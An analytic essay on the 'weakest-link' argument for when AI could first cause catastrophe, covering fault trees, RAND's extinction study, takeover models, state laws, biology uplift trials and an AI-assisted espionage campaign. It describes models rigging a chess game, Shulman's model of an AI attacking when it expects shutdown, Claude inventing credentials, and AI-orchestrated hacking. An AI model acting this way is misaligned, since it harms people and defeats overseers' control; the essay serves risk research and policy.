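# The weakest-link argument about AI catastrophe: which capabilities a catastrophe needs, and whether the slowest one sets the date

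## The weakest-link argument and its terms

The weakest-link argument is about when artificial intelligence (AI) could first cause a catastrophe. People who use it think no single skill would be enough. To take control of a society against its people's wishes, an AI system would have to plan over long periods, break into computers, persuade or deceive people, and acquire money and computing power. They conclude that whichever of these skills develops last determines the earliest date a catastrophe could happen.

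The weakest-link argument appears in company safety policies, expert assessments and forecasts, most often in discussions of loss of control. In that outcome, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, loss of control would require a combination of advanced capabilities, but experts disagree about which ones and how advanced they would need to be. The argument also applies to misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm.

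### The premises

Once someone has fixed which catastrophe is meant, the argument has four premises.

1. The catastrophe needs a set of capabilities, and if one of them is missing it cannot happen.
2. Nothing can stand in for a missing capability: no human helper, purchased service, tool or run of repeated attempts.
3. The capabilities mature at different times.
4. No other route to the same catastrophe needs an easier set, meaning one that is complete sooner.

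The catastrophe therefore first becomes possible when the last capability in the set arrives. This is called the gating capability. A route is one causal path from what AI systems can do to the catastrophe, and a substitute is anything that replaces a missing capability.

The conclusion is only about when a catastrophe becomes possible, and the catastrophe may come much later or never. The premise that capabilities mature at different times matters less than its place in the list suggests, because the last capability to arrive would set the date even if they all arrived in the same month. Staggered arrival adds a period in which people can see part of the danger in place and prepare for the rest.

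### Gates and the danger date

Safety engineers use fault tree analysis to represent this kind of structure. They begin with an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and work backwards through the component failures, human errors and outside events that could combine to produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Two kinds of logic gate connect the events. An AND gate switches on only when all of its inputs are on, and an OR gate switches on when at least one is. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to produce the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed.

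In the weakest-link argument, the top event is the catastrophe. Each route to it is conjunctive, meaning it is an AND gate with capabilities as its inputs. An OR gate joins the routes, so the overall risk is disjunctive, since any one open route is enough.

A simpler diagram, with an arrow from each capability to whatever it enables, would lose this structure, because each arrow means that one capability is sufficient by itself for the next. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), which treats such diagrams formally, points out that they cannot show that a result needs two capabilities together without an extra node to represent the pair.

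The gates lead directly to a formula. Assume that a capability, once some AI system has it, does not go away again. An AND gate then switches on when its slowest input does, so a route opens on the latest of its capabilities' arrival dates. An OR gate switches on with its fastest input, so the catastrophe becomes possible when the earliest route opens. Hence:

danger date = the minimum, over routes, of (the maximum, over that route's required capabilities, of their arrival dates)

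Here is an example with invented dates.

| Route | Arrival dates of the skills it needs | Date the route opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2026, 2028, 2032 | 2032 |
| B | 2027, 2029 | 2029 |

The danger date is 2029. An analyst who had studied only route A would have put it three years too late, even with every individual date correct. The danger date would not move if the last skill on route A slipped to 2040, or if a breakthrough brought the 2028 skill forward. Delaying route B's last skill to 2035 would move the danger date only to 2032, when route A opens. If a hired specialist could do the work of route B's last skill, that route would open in 2027.

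Nobody has real dates this precise. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that threat models link to loss of control, using systems available up to mid-2025. Only two of the studies covered autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, and they pointed in opposite directions. The review assessed each property separately and did not model how the properties combine, which is what an AND gate represents.

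### Capability, propensity and access

The arrival dates in the formula are dates for capabilities in a narrow sense. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform when its users draw out its abilities as well as possible and give it enough resources. Its propensities are the behaviours it tends to display in real use. The playbook separates both from affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system's surroundings offer, and from permissions, which are the authorisations people give it to use those affordances. Affordances and permissions together make up a system's access.

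A system can have any of these without the others. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study that measures power-seeking in AI models, cites an experiment in which models told to beat a chess engine manipulated the game to force a win when they were losing. That propensity is worrying, but it could do no damage in that setting. Two systems running the same model can also differ in access. One that controls cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. A developer can grant access in an afternoon and withdraw it the next day, so access has no maturing date as a capability does.

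The formula leaves out propensity and access, and this is usually justified as caution. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate tests for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to apply them harmfully. As a rule of thumb, it suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend). A danger date computed on this assumption is the date when lack of ability stops preventing a catastrophe. After that, safety depends on what the system tends to do, what people ask it to do and what they let it access.

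The analysis still has to include access, because access affects which capabilities a route needs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a narrow capability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface. For example, a system that already holds an administrator's credentials does not need to break in. A list of required capabilities therefore makes sense only if it states the level of access it assumes.

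Published lists often mix abilities with tendencies. The eight properties that Uuk and colleagues assessed include persuasion and autonomous replication, which are abilities, as well as reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) and self-preservation, which are largely tendencies. Stix and colleagues similarly criticize the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI for listing resistance to goal modification as a capability. Using such a list unchanged in the formula would require an arrival date for a tendency, but a tendency may appear in one model and be absent from its successor.

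### Conjunctions of capabilities and conjunctions of propositions

Writers on AI risk also use "conjunctive" in another sense. The reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* applies it to models in which disaster requires several propositions to all be true. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of existential risk from power-seeking AI has six such propositions. The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued for a disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions would be enough for disaster.

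A catastrophe that requires several capabilities cannot happen until the last of them arrives. If AI systems keep improving, each capability may be nearly certain to arrive eventually, in which case a longer list of requirements can delay the catastrophe but does not make it unlikely. A proposition such as "developers fail to notice the problem" is different, because it may be false however long one waits. When a catastrophe requires several propositions to be true, it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. People who confuse the two kinds of requirement tend to conclude that a catastrophe needing ten capabilities must be improbable, as a story needing ten coincidences would be.

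A conjunction of propositions can contain a conjunction of capabilities. For example, one of the propositions may be "AI systems are able to take control", which several different sets of capabilities could make true. The weakest-link argument is itself a conjunction of propositions, so someone who is 70 per cent sure that no substitute exists can be at most 70 per cent sure that all four premises hold. Doubt about any of the premises therefore weakens the argument's case for a late danger date.

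### Reassurance, planning and warning

People use this argument for opposite purposes, and some use it to reassure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, said that current systems could not yet use many capabilities in combination, over long periods and in real environments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, said that current capabilities were still insufficient for loss of control. However, it cites the February report, so it is weak evidence that this was still true six months later. The February report also said that the length of task AI agents could handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a reason to expect change.

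Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made a fuller version of the reassuring argument. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to later catastrophe. The report excluded cases in which deliberate human harm plays a central role, where a person might supply whatever the model lacks. By *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". As the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lays it out, the later case has the structure of the weakest-link argument. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to undermine oversight undetected, and claims that the list covers the possibilities well enough. The post calls that last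 claim unsatisfying, since the support for it amounts to the company having thought hard and found no other routes.

Others use the argument to plan. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then setting thresholds at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to follow them. Evaluators watch for a model approaching a threshold, and the company prepares protections before it gets there. Google treats a model below every threshold as an acceptable risk because such a model should lack the capabilities that severe harm requires. A planner may also try to withhold a capability, for example by filtering training data, which can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.

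The argument can equally serve as a warning. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* compares dangerous capabilities to pieces of a puzzle and points out that the ones already in place keep improving while the last is missing. If automated AI research comes late, persuasion will have had extra years to improve, so the delay that reassures some readers also makes the full set of capabilities more dangerous. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving*, a page in a project that tracks dangerous capabilities, claims that takeover scenarios like the one it describes become possible once AI systems have the capabilities it lists.

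Using the argument to reassure takes different evidence from using it to warn. To reassure, an assessor has to show that, for every route to catastrophe, the system lacks at least one required capability that nothing can replace. A single missing capability is enough only if every route needs it. To warn, an assessor has to find only one route for which the system has every listed capability, but that list must be sufficient as well as necessary. The first premise is only that the capabilities are necessary, so a system could have every one on a published list and still lack something that nobody thought to include.

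### Where the premises are weak

Stix and colleagues find that researchers have not agreed which capabilities are necessary for loss of control, what sub-skills make them up or at what level they become critical, which casts doubt on the idea that a catastrophe needs a definite set of capabilities. Users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing capability, as Shevlane and colleagues note, so the claim that nothing can stand in for one does not always hold. Capabilities may not mature at clearly different times, because many of them seem to rise with general ability and could arrive close together. The claim that no easier route exists depends on a complete list of routes, and Jackson and colleagues warn that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify failures in advance, an assumption that fits AI systems poorly.

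Misjudging substitutes, omitting routes, or listing a capability that a route could do without makes the computed date too late. Leaving out a capability that a route needs makes it too early. If the capabilities arrive together, the formula still gives the right date, but people have little or no time beforehand to watch the danger develop.

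## Decide which catastrophe is meant

The danger date depends on the catastrophe, because each catastrophe can happen by its own routes and each route requires its own capabilities. People often don't say which catastrophe they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. The two estimates are similar, but they may be for different events.

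Specialists also define their terms differently. In a risk assessment for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use "existential risk" for human extinction and "global catastrophic risk" for incidents that harm civilisation or set it back worldwide. The philosopher Bales (2025), following Toby Ord, also counts unrecoverable collapse and permanent, dystopian dictatorship as existential catastrophes. A list of capabilities that is right for one definition may be far too long for the other.

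People who talk about AI catastrophe usually mean one of four outcomes: extinction, permanent disempowerment (people survive but lose control of their future for good), the collapse of civilisation, or mass casualties. The danger date is when the first route to the chosen outcome becomes possible. Choosing mass casualties instead of extinction can bring that date forward but cannot delay it. Anything that kills everyone also kills ten million people, so every route to extinction is also a route to mass casualties, and mass casualties have other routes too.

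Disempowerment fits this order less neatly. People could lose control of society without anyone dying, and civilisation could collapse with no person or machine taking control of it. An analyst therefore has to list the capabilities needed for disempowerment separately.

### RAND's study of extinction

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could go from its current abilities to posing a catastrophic threat. The most direct attempt at such an account for extinction is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published in May 2025.

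Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The researchers then examined three scenarios, asking only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count any disaster that left survivors able to rebuild the species.

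In the nuclear scenario, they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

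The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves once the pandemic began. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether a pathogen was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

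The last scenario was malicious geoengineering, or deliberate interference with the climate. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but that mass production of far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The study therefore does not rule out human extinction caused by AI. They also acknowledged that an attacker could combine methods, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone.

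Across the scenarios, they identified four things an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to keep running once no people are left to maintain it;
4. the ability to talk or trick people into helping it, and to keep its activities hidden.

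They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, so the list fits the weakest-link argument, which needs every item to be necessary. Vermeer's article describes all four as capabilities, but an objective is a propensity, so there is no date at which it matures. A person could give it to a model as an instruction.

Two of the others are only partly capabilities. Control of physical systems depends on the access people grant, and running without maintainers depends on how many capable robots exist as well as on the AI directing them. Another RAND paper, on robotics and frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". If the robots are already in place, an AI's physical reach could grow very quickly.

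### Taking control before causing extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that RAND studied attacks that kill everyone directly, while those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

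The Dutch example shows that a population may stop resisting after relatively few deaths, but taking control could still require many capabilities. The Dutch surrendered to a state whose army had already invaded and could occupy the country, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army.

The objection weakens RAND's list in one respect. An AI that had taken control could keep people working in power stations and data centres while it built machines to replace them. It would need to do without human maintainers before the last people died, but not before it took over. An assessor who treats that ability as the gating capability for extinction may get the date of extinction right but miss the earlier date after which people can no longer prevent it.

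### What lesser catastrophes can do without

RAND's requirements change if a catastrophe can leave survivors. An AI does not need to control physical systems if it can get people to act. In one nuclear route that RAND considered, disinformation or manipulated technical data convinces leaders that a strike is necessary, and human officers launch the weapons. RAND judged that such a war would not cause extinction, but it would still be among the worst disasters in history.

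Deception is unnecessary when someone with the relevant access wants the harm to happen, or when nobody realises that a system is unsafe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* includes a scenario in which automated systems miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence and cause an unintended escalation. No AI in that scenario has to deceive anyone or have the objective of killing people. RAND considered such an objective essential because it did not believe extinction could happen by accident, but that reasoning does not carry over to smaller disasters.

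An AI has to operate without human maintainers only if it must outlast them. An attack that destroyed much of civilisation would still be a catastrophe if it also shut down the AI. An AI that depends on people might be reluctant to launch such an attack, since it would destroy its own electricity supply. But that reluctance does not make the AI incapable of the attack, and it gives no protection against a person who would use the AI to attack and does not care whether it survives.

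So none of RAND's four requirements applies to every catastrophe short of extinction. A particular route to catastrophe may still need one of them at a very high level. Misleading a nuclear command, for example, would take deception good enough to get past people and procedures designed to catch false alarms.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve "complete world domination". *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) added a lower standard, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more.

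The two standards can require different defences. In the chapter that the post summarises (also published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024), Sotala observes that some defences might stop an AI from gaining a decisive advantage but not a major one. An AI with only a major advantage could also threaten limited harm to extort resources it lacked the skill to acquire otherwise.

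Sotala calls the abilities that could bring about such an advantage "crucial capabilities", and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. A system with the right ones could be dangerous even if it were unremarkable at everything else, and so not a superintelligence, which outperforms people in every domain. According to the publisher's summary of *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, such capabilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, and superintelligence. This leaves open whether a single superhuman skill would be enough.

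How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on its surroundings. For example, the level of biological skill that would pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself against disease. Sotala also points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal. That person's power comes from access, so the example does not show how skilled an AI without such access would have to be. Sotala gives no levels or dates for his crucial capabilities.

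He does explain why an AI might act before it was ready to take over. He uses a simple model from 2010 by Carl Shulman, in which a rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

P is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and U is the value it expects from each result. Suppose success is worth 100 to it and failure 0. If it expects to get 60 by cooperating, it attacks only when it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it expects its developers to shut it down soon, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5 per cent would be enough. A rival AI that might seize control first also lowers the threshold, because it makes waiting less valuable.

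An AI that lacks something it needs for a takeover might therefore attempt one anyway, particularly if it misjudged its chances. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak, uncontrolled AIs do this and cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. We therefore can't conclude that nobody is in danger just because a takeover would fail.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

Lawmakers have set the threshold far below Sotala's ten million deaths. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft described by the California State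 Assembly had set the human toll at more than 100 people.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same figures as the final California law. The New York State Senate bill text adds that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

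Under both laws, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These form an OR gate, and each requires few capabilities. To help with a weapon, an AI needs expert knowledge and the ability to convey it, while a person supplies the intention, the materials and the physical work. To carry out a cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property, it needs hacking skill and enough autonomy to work unsupervised. The attack might not involve persuasion, a long-term plan for power or an attempt to escape from the developer. Evading control is the most similar to the loss-of-control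 scenarios, but a single incident in which more than 50 people die is far less severe than permanent disempowerment.

The definition also requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, so it covers a model that supplies the one thing a human attacker was missing. At this threshold, the argument that the model lacks some other necessary capability is weak unless the attacker lacks it too.

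The legal definition still excludes some larger catastrophes. In what Sotala calls the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more functions to AI systems because it is profitable, until the systems make all the decisions. Humanity could permanently lose its power this way without a deadly incident or a model evading its developer's control, and so without anything that the California or New York law would class as a catastrophe.

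Company definitions can differ from the legal ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model found unable to cause harm on that scale might still be able to cause the harm described in SB 53. Both state laws require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so readers can check which standard a company's assessment applies.

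### Required capabilities by outcome

In the table below, the extinction row follows RAND's list and the last row follows the two state laws. The rows between them are inferences from the scenarios already described, and no study has tested them.

| Outcome | What the AI must be able to do | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by direct attack | Control physical systems, deceive people, avoid detection and keep running after people are gone | None of these, according to RAND |
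| Permanent disempowerment by force | Overcome resistance and then hold on to power | Reaching every survivor; running without human workers at first |
| Permanent disempowerment by gradual handover | Work well enough that people keep giving it more decisions | Hacking, weapons and possibly deception |
| Collapse of civilisation | Disrupt essential systems, or help cause a major war, on a scale that societies cannot absorb | Surviving the collapse; governing afterwards |
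| Ten million deaths | Overcome society's defences with one or more crucial capabilities, or misuse powerful access it already has | A full set of takeover skills |
| Harm at the level of SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Give expert help with a weapon, commit a serious cyberattack or crime unsupervised, or evade control | Anything a human accomplice supplies; any ability to take power |

One very demanding capability can arrive later than three easy ones, so a catastrophe with a shorter list of required capabilities won't always become possible earlier. We can be certain of the order only when one outcome includes another. For example, extinction counts as at least ten million deaths, so the date for ten million deaths can't be later than the date for extinction.

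The table also shows that a missing capability may count against only one kind of catastrophe. If an assessor showed that no AI system can keep itself running without people, that would be a strong argument against extinction by direct attack in the near future. It would barely affect the other rows, in which people are still there to maintain the machines or the AI does not need to survive. Axios does not include independence from human maintainers in its list of what AI would still need for humanity to lose control. It lists better planning over long periods without human help, concealing what it does, escaping oversight, getting into real-world systems and withstanding attempts to shut it down.

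### Whether a lesser catastrophe would be a warning

Some lesser catastrophes need fewer capabilities, so one of them could well happen first. It might alert people in time to prevent something worse, or leave them less able to prevent it.

On the optimistic view, a disaster clearly caused by AI would settle disputes about whether the danger is real while AI systems still lacked the capabilities to do worse. Shulman's inequality gives this some support because it implies that an AI with poor prospects may attack early and fail. The warning might even come without any deaths. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York will require a report within 72 hours. In both states, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside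 a test designed to provoke it.

In the pessimistic case, a disaster damages people's ability to respond to the next one. Sotala describes a state of "global turbulence", in which existing institutions are under strain and coordination and long-term planning become harder. Another AI project could then go out of control and do more damage than it would have before. RAND makes a similar point about extinction, warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe even if it was large enough to recover. If the capability an attacker needs depends on society's defences, weaker defences bring the danger date forward without any improvement in AI.

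A large enough disaster could also push that date back. RAND's report predicts that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down. AI development would presumably stop too.

The size of the disaster probably matters most. An incident that killed 60 people would leave governments, courts and laboratories able to investigate and respond, whereas one that killed ten million could overwhelm them. But even a small incident is a useful warning only if people recognise what it means. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control. There is no direct evidence either way, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on Sotala's scale. A safety plan that relies on a warning should therefore specify what would count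 as one and who would act on it.

Some precautions do not depend on which disaster comes first. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would all limit the damage an attacker could do with a given set of capabilities.

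## Establish who acts and what they already have

The capabilities an AI needs also depend on who is trying to cause the catastrophe. A person who uses AI to do harm supplies the goal and decides when to act, wait or give up. They also have a body that can handle equipment, a bank account, a legal identity, and whatever access comes with their job or contacts. The AI only has to supply what the person lacks. An AI attempting a takeover against human wishes has to provide all of this itself or get it from someone else. Misuse therefore usually requires fewer AI capabilities, and the same route to catastrophe can become feasible years earlier if a willing person is involved.

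### Ladders and gates

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 article, offers a way to track what the actor and the AI each contribute. Its author, Carter Musheno, is an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The article defines a "gate" as the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. (These gates are unrelated to the logic gates of a fault tree.) A high gate is hard to reach, whether or not the outcome behind it is especially bad. The actor reaches a gate by climbing a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, infrastructure, staff, access and authority. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others.

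An untrained person who wanted to produce a pathogen would start with almost none of the capabilities needed. AI can provide knowledge, a written plan and advice when something goes wrong, but not the materials or the laboratory.

A trained expert may already have some of the capabilities a catastrophe needs, so the same model can bring the expert much closer to having them all. CSIS cites work from 2026 in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that kill bacteria, tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 that worked. The project also required expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice could have done little with the designs.

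Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where the likely actor is a state. AI cannot give an ordinary person enriched uranium or a weapons programme. But in a 2025 paper summarised by CSIS, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear facilities. AI might also make a secret programme harder to spot, although international inspectors are exploring AI tools too.

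The formula for the danger date should therefore count only the capabilities an actor lacks, so that a route opens for that actor when the last of them arrives. Suppose, with invented dates, that a route needs three things: specialist design work, which AI can do from 2027; practical guidance good enough for a beginner, which it can give from 2030; and a staffed facility, which it can replace only from 2038.

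| Actor | What the actor lacks | Date the route opens |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Design, practical skill and a facility | 2038 |
| Trained expert with a laboratory | Design | 2027 |
| State with a complete programme | Nothing | Already open |

An assessor who considered only novices would set the date for the expert eleven years too late. No AI capability sets the date for the state. AI could still make the state's programme faster, cheaper or easier to hide, which would make a catastrophe more likely without changing when it first became possible. That is one reason CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model.

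### Written plans and finished work

The most direct evidence on what AI adds comes from experiments with novices in biology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether novices could use such answers to do laboratory work.

Beginners can turn them into better plans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. Those using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This means their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If a hypothetical 20 per cent of the internet group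 had succeeded, the same odds ratio would put the AI group at about 54 per cent. The institute scores feasibility out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scale.

Other written or computer-based tests gave similar results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

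Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assessed finished laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, without protocols or teachers, on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

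Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the success rates the researchers saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, in an analysis devised after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect for beginners using those models, but a modest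 effect remains quite possible.

### What held the novices back

Tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by practice and find hard to write down, is the obvious explanation for the gap between plans and finished work. If it were the whole explanation, better advice from AI would help little, and the physical work would remain the bottleneck.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that poor manual skill was not the whole explanation for the novices' failures. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, they reread the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one task that began with a choice people could make entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked.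 The original records had suggested that 56 had chosen correctly, which made manual skill seem to be the problem. Many of those who did not use a workable approach had received wrong advice from the models. Among the 29 who did, the success rate was 41 per cent, which is respectable for beginners, though they may also have been the more able participants.

Wrong advice is a gap in AI capability that can close. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they expect future trials could find a larger benefit.

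Some researchers also think people exaggerate the manual barrier. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemistry to build a bomb. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates basic laboratory skills, which take weeks or months to learn, from expert judgement, which takes years.

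The trial fits that distinction fairly well. Its 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, about four working weeks, so it ended roughly when Jia and colleagues would expect basic competence to begin. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. A determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

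Hong and colleagues also gave the trial's participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. They split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Their results do not show that any of the successful participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project.

People with some training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises this possibility, and if it is right, the novice trial is a poor guide to the actors who are already closest to having the capabilities a catastrophe needs. The evidence on whether heavier use helps is mixed. UK AISI found in its internal laboratory studies that novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task where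 enough people succeeded to check.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

AI does far more of the work in hacking, where everything happens on computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

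The company estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. The people picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision about which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

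These percentages don't measure how close AI was to working without people. On a conjunctive route, a decision that takes ten minutes can be as necessary as a task that takes four hours. The attackers may have kept the decisions for themselves because they wanted control or could not trust Claude with them. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, including credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

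Anthropic also warns that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now mount attacks of this kind. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because its operators were well funded, had built their own software to coordinate many copies of Claude, and seem to have had other teams ready to take over the access they gained.

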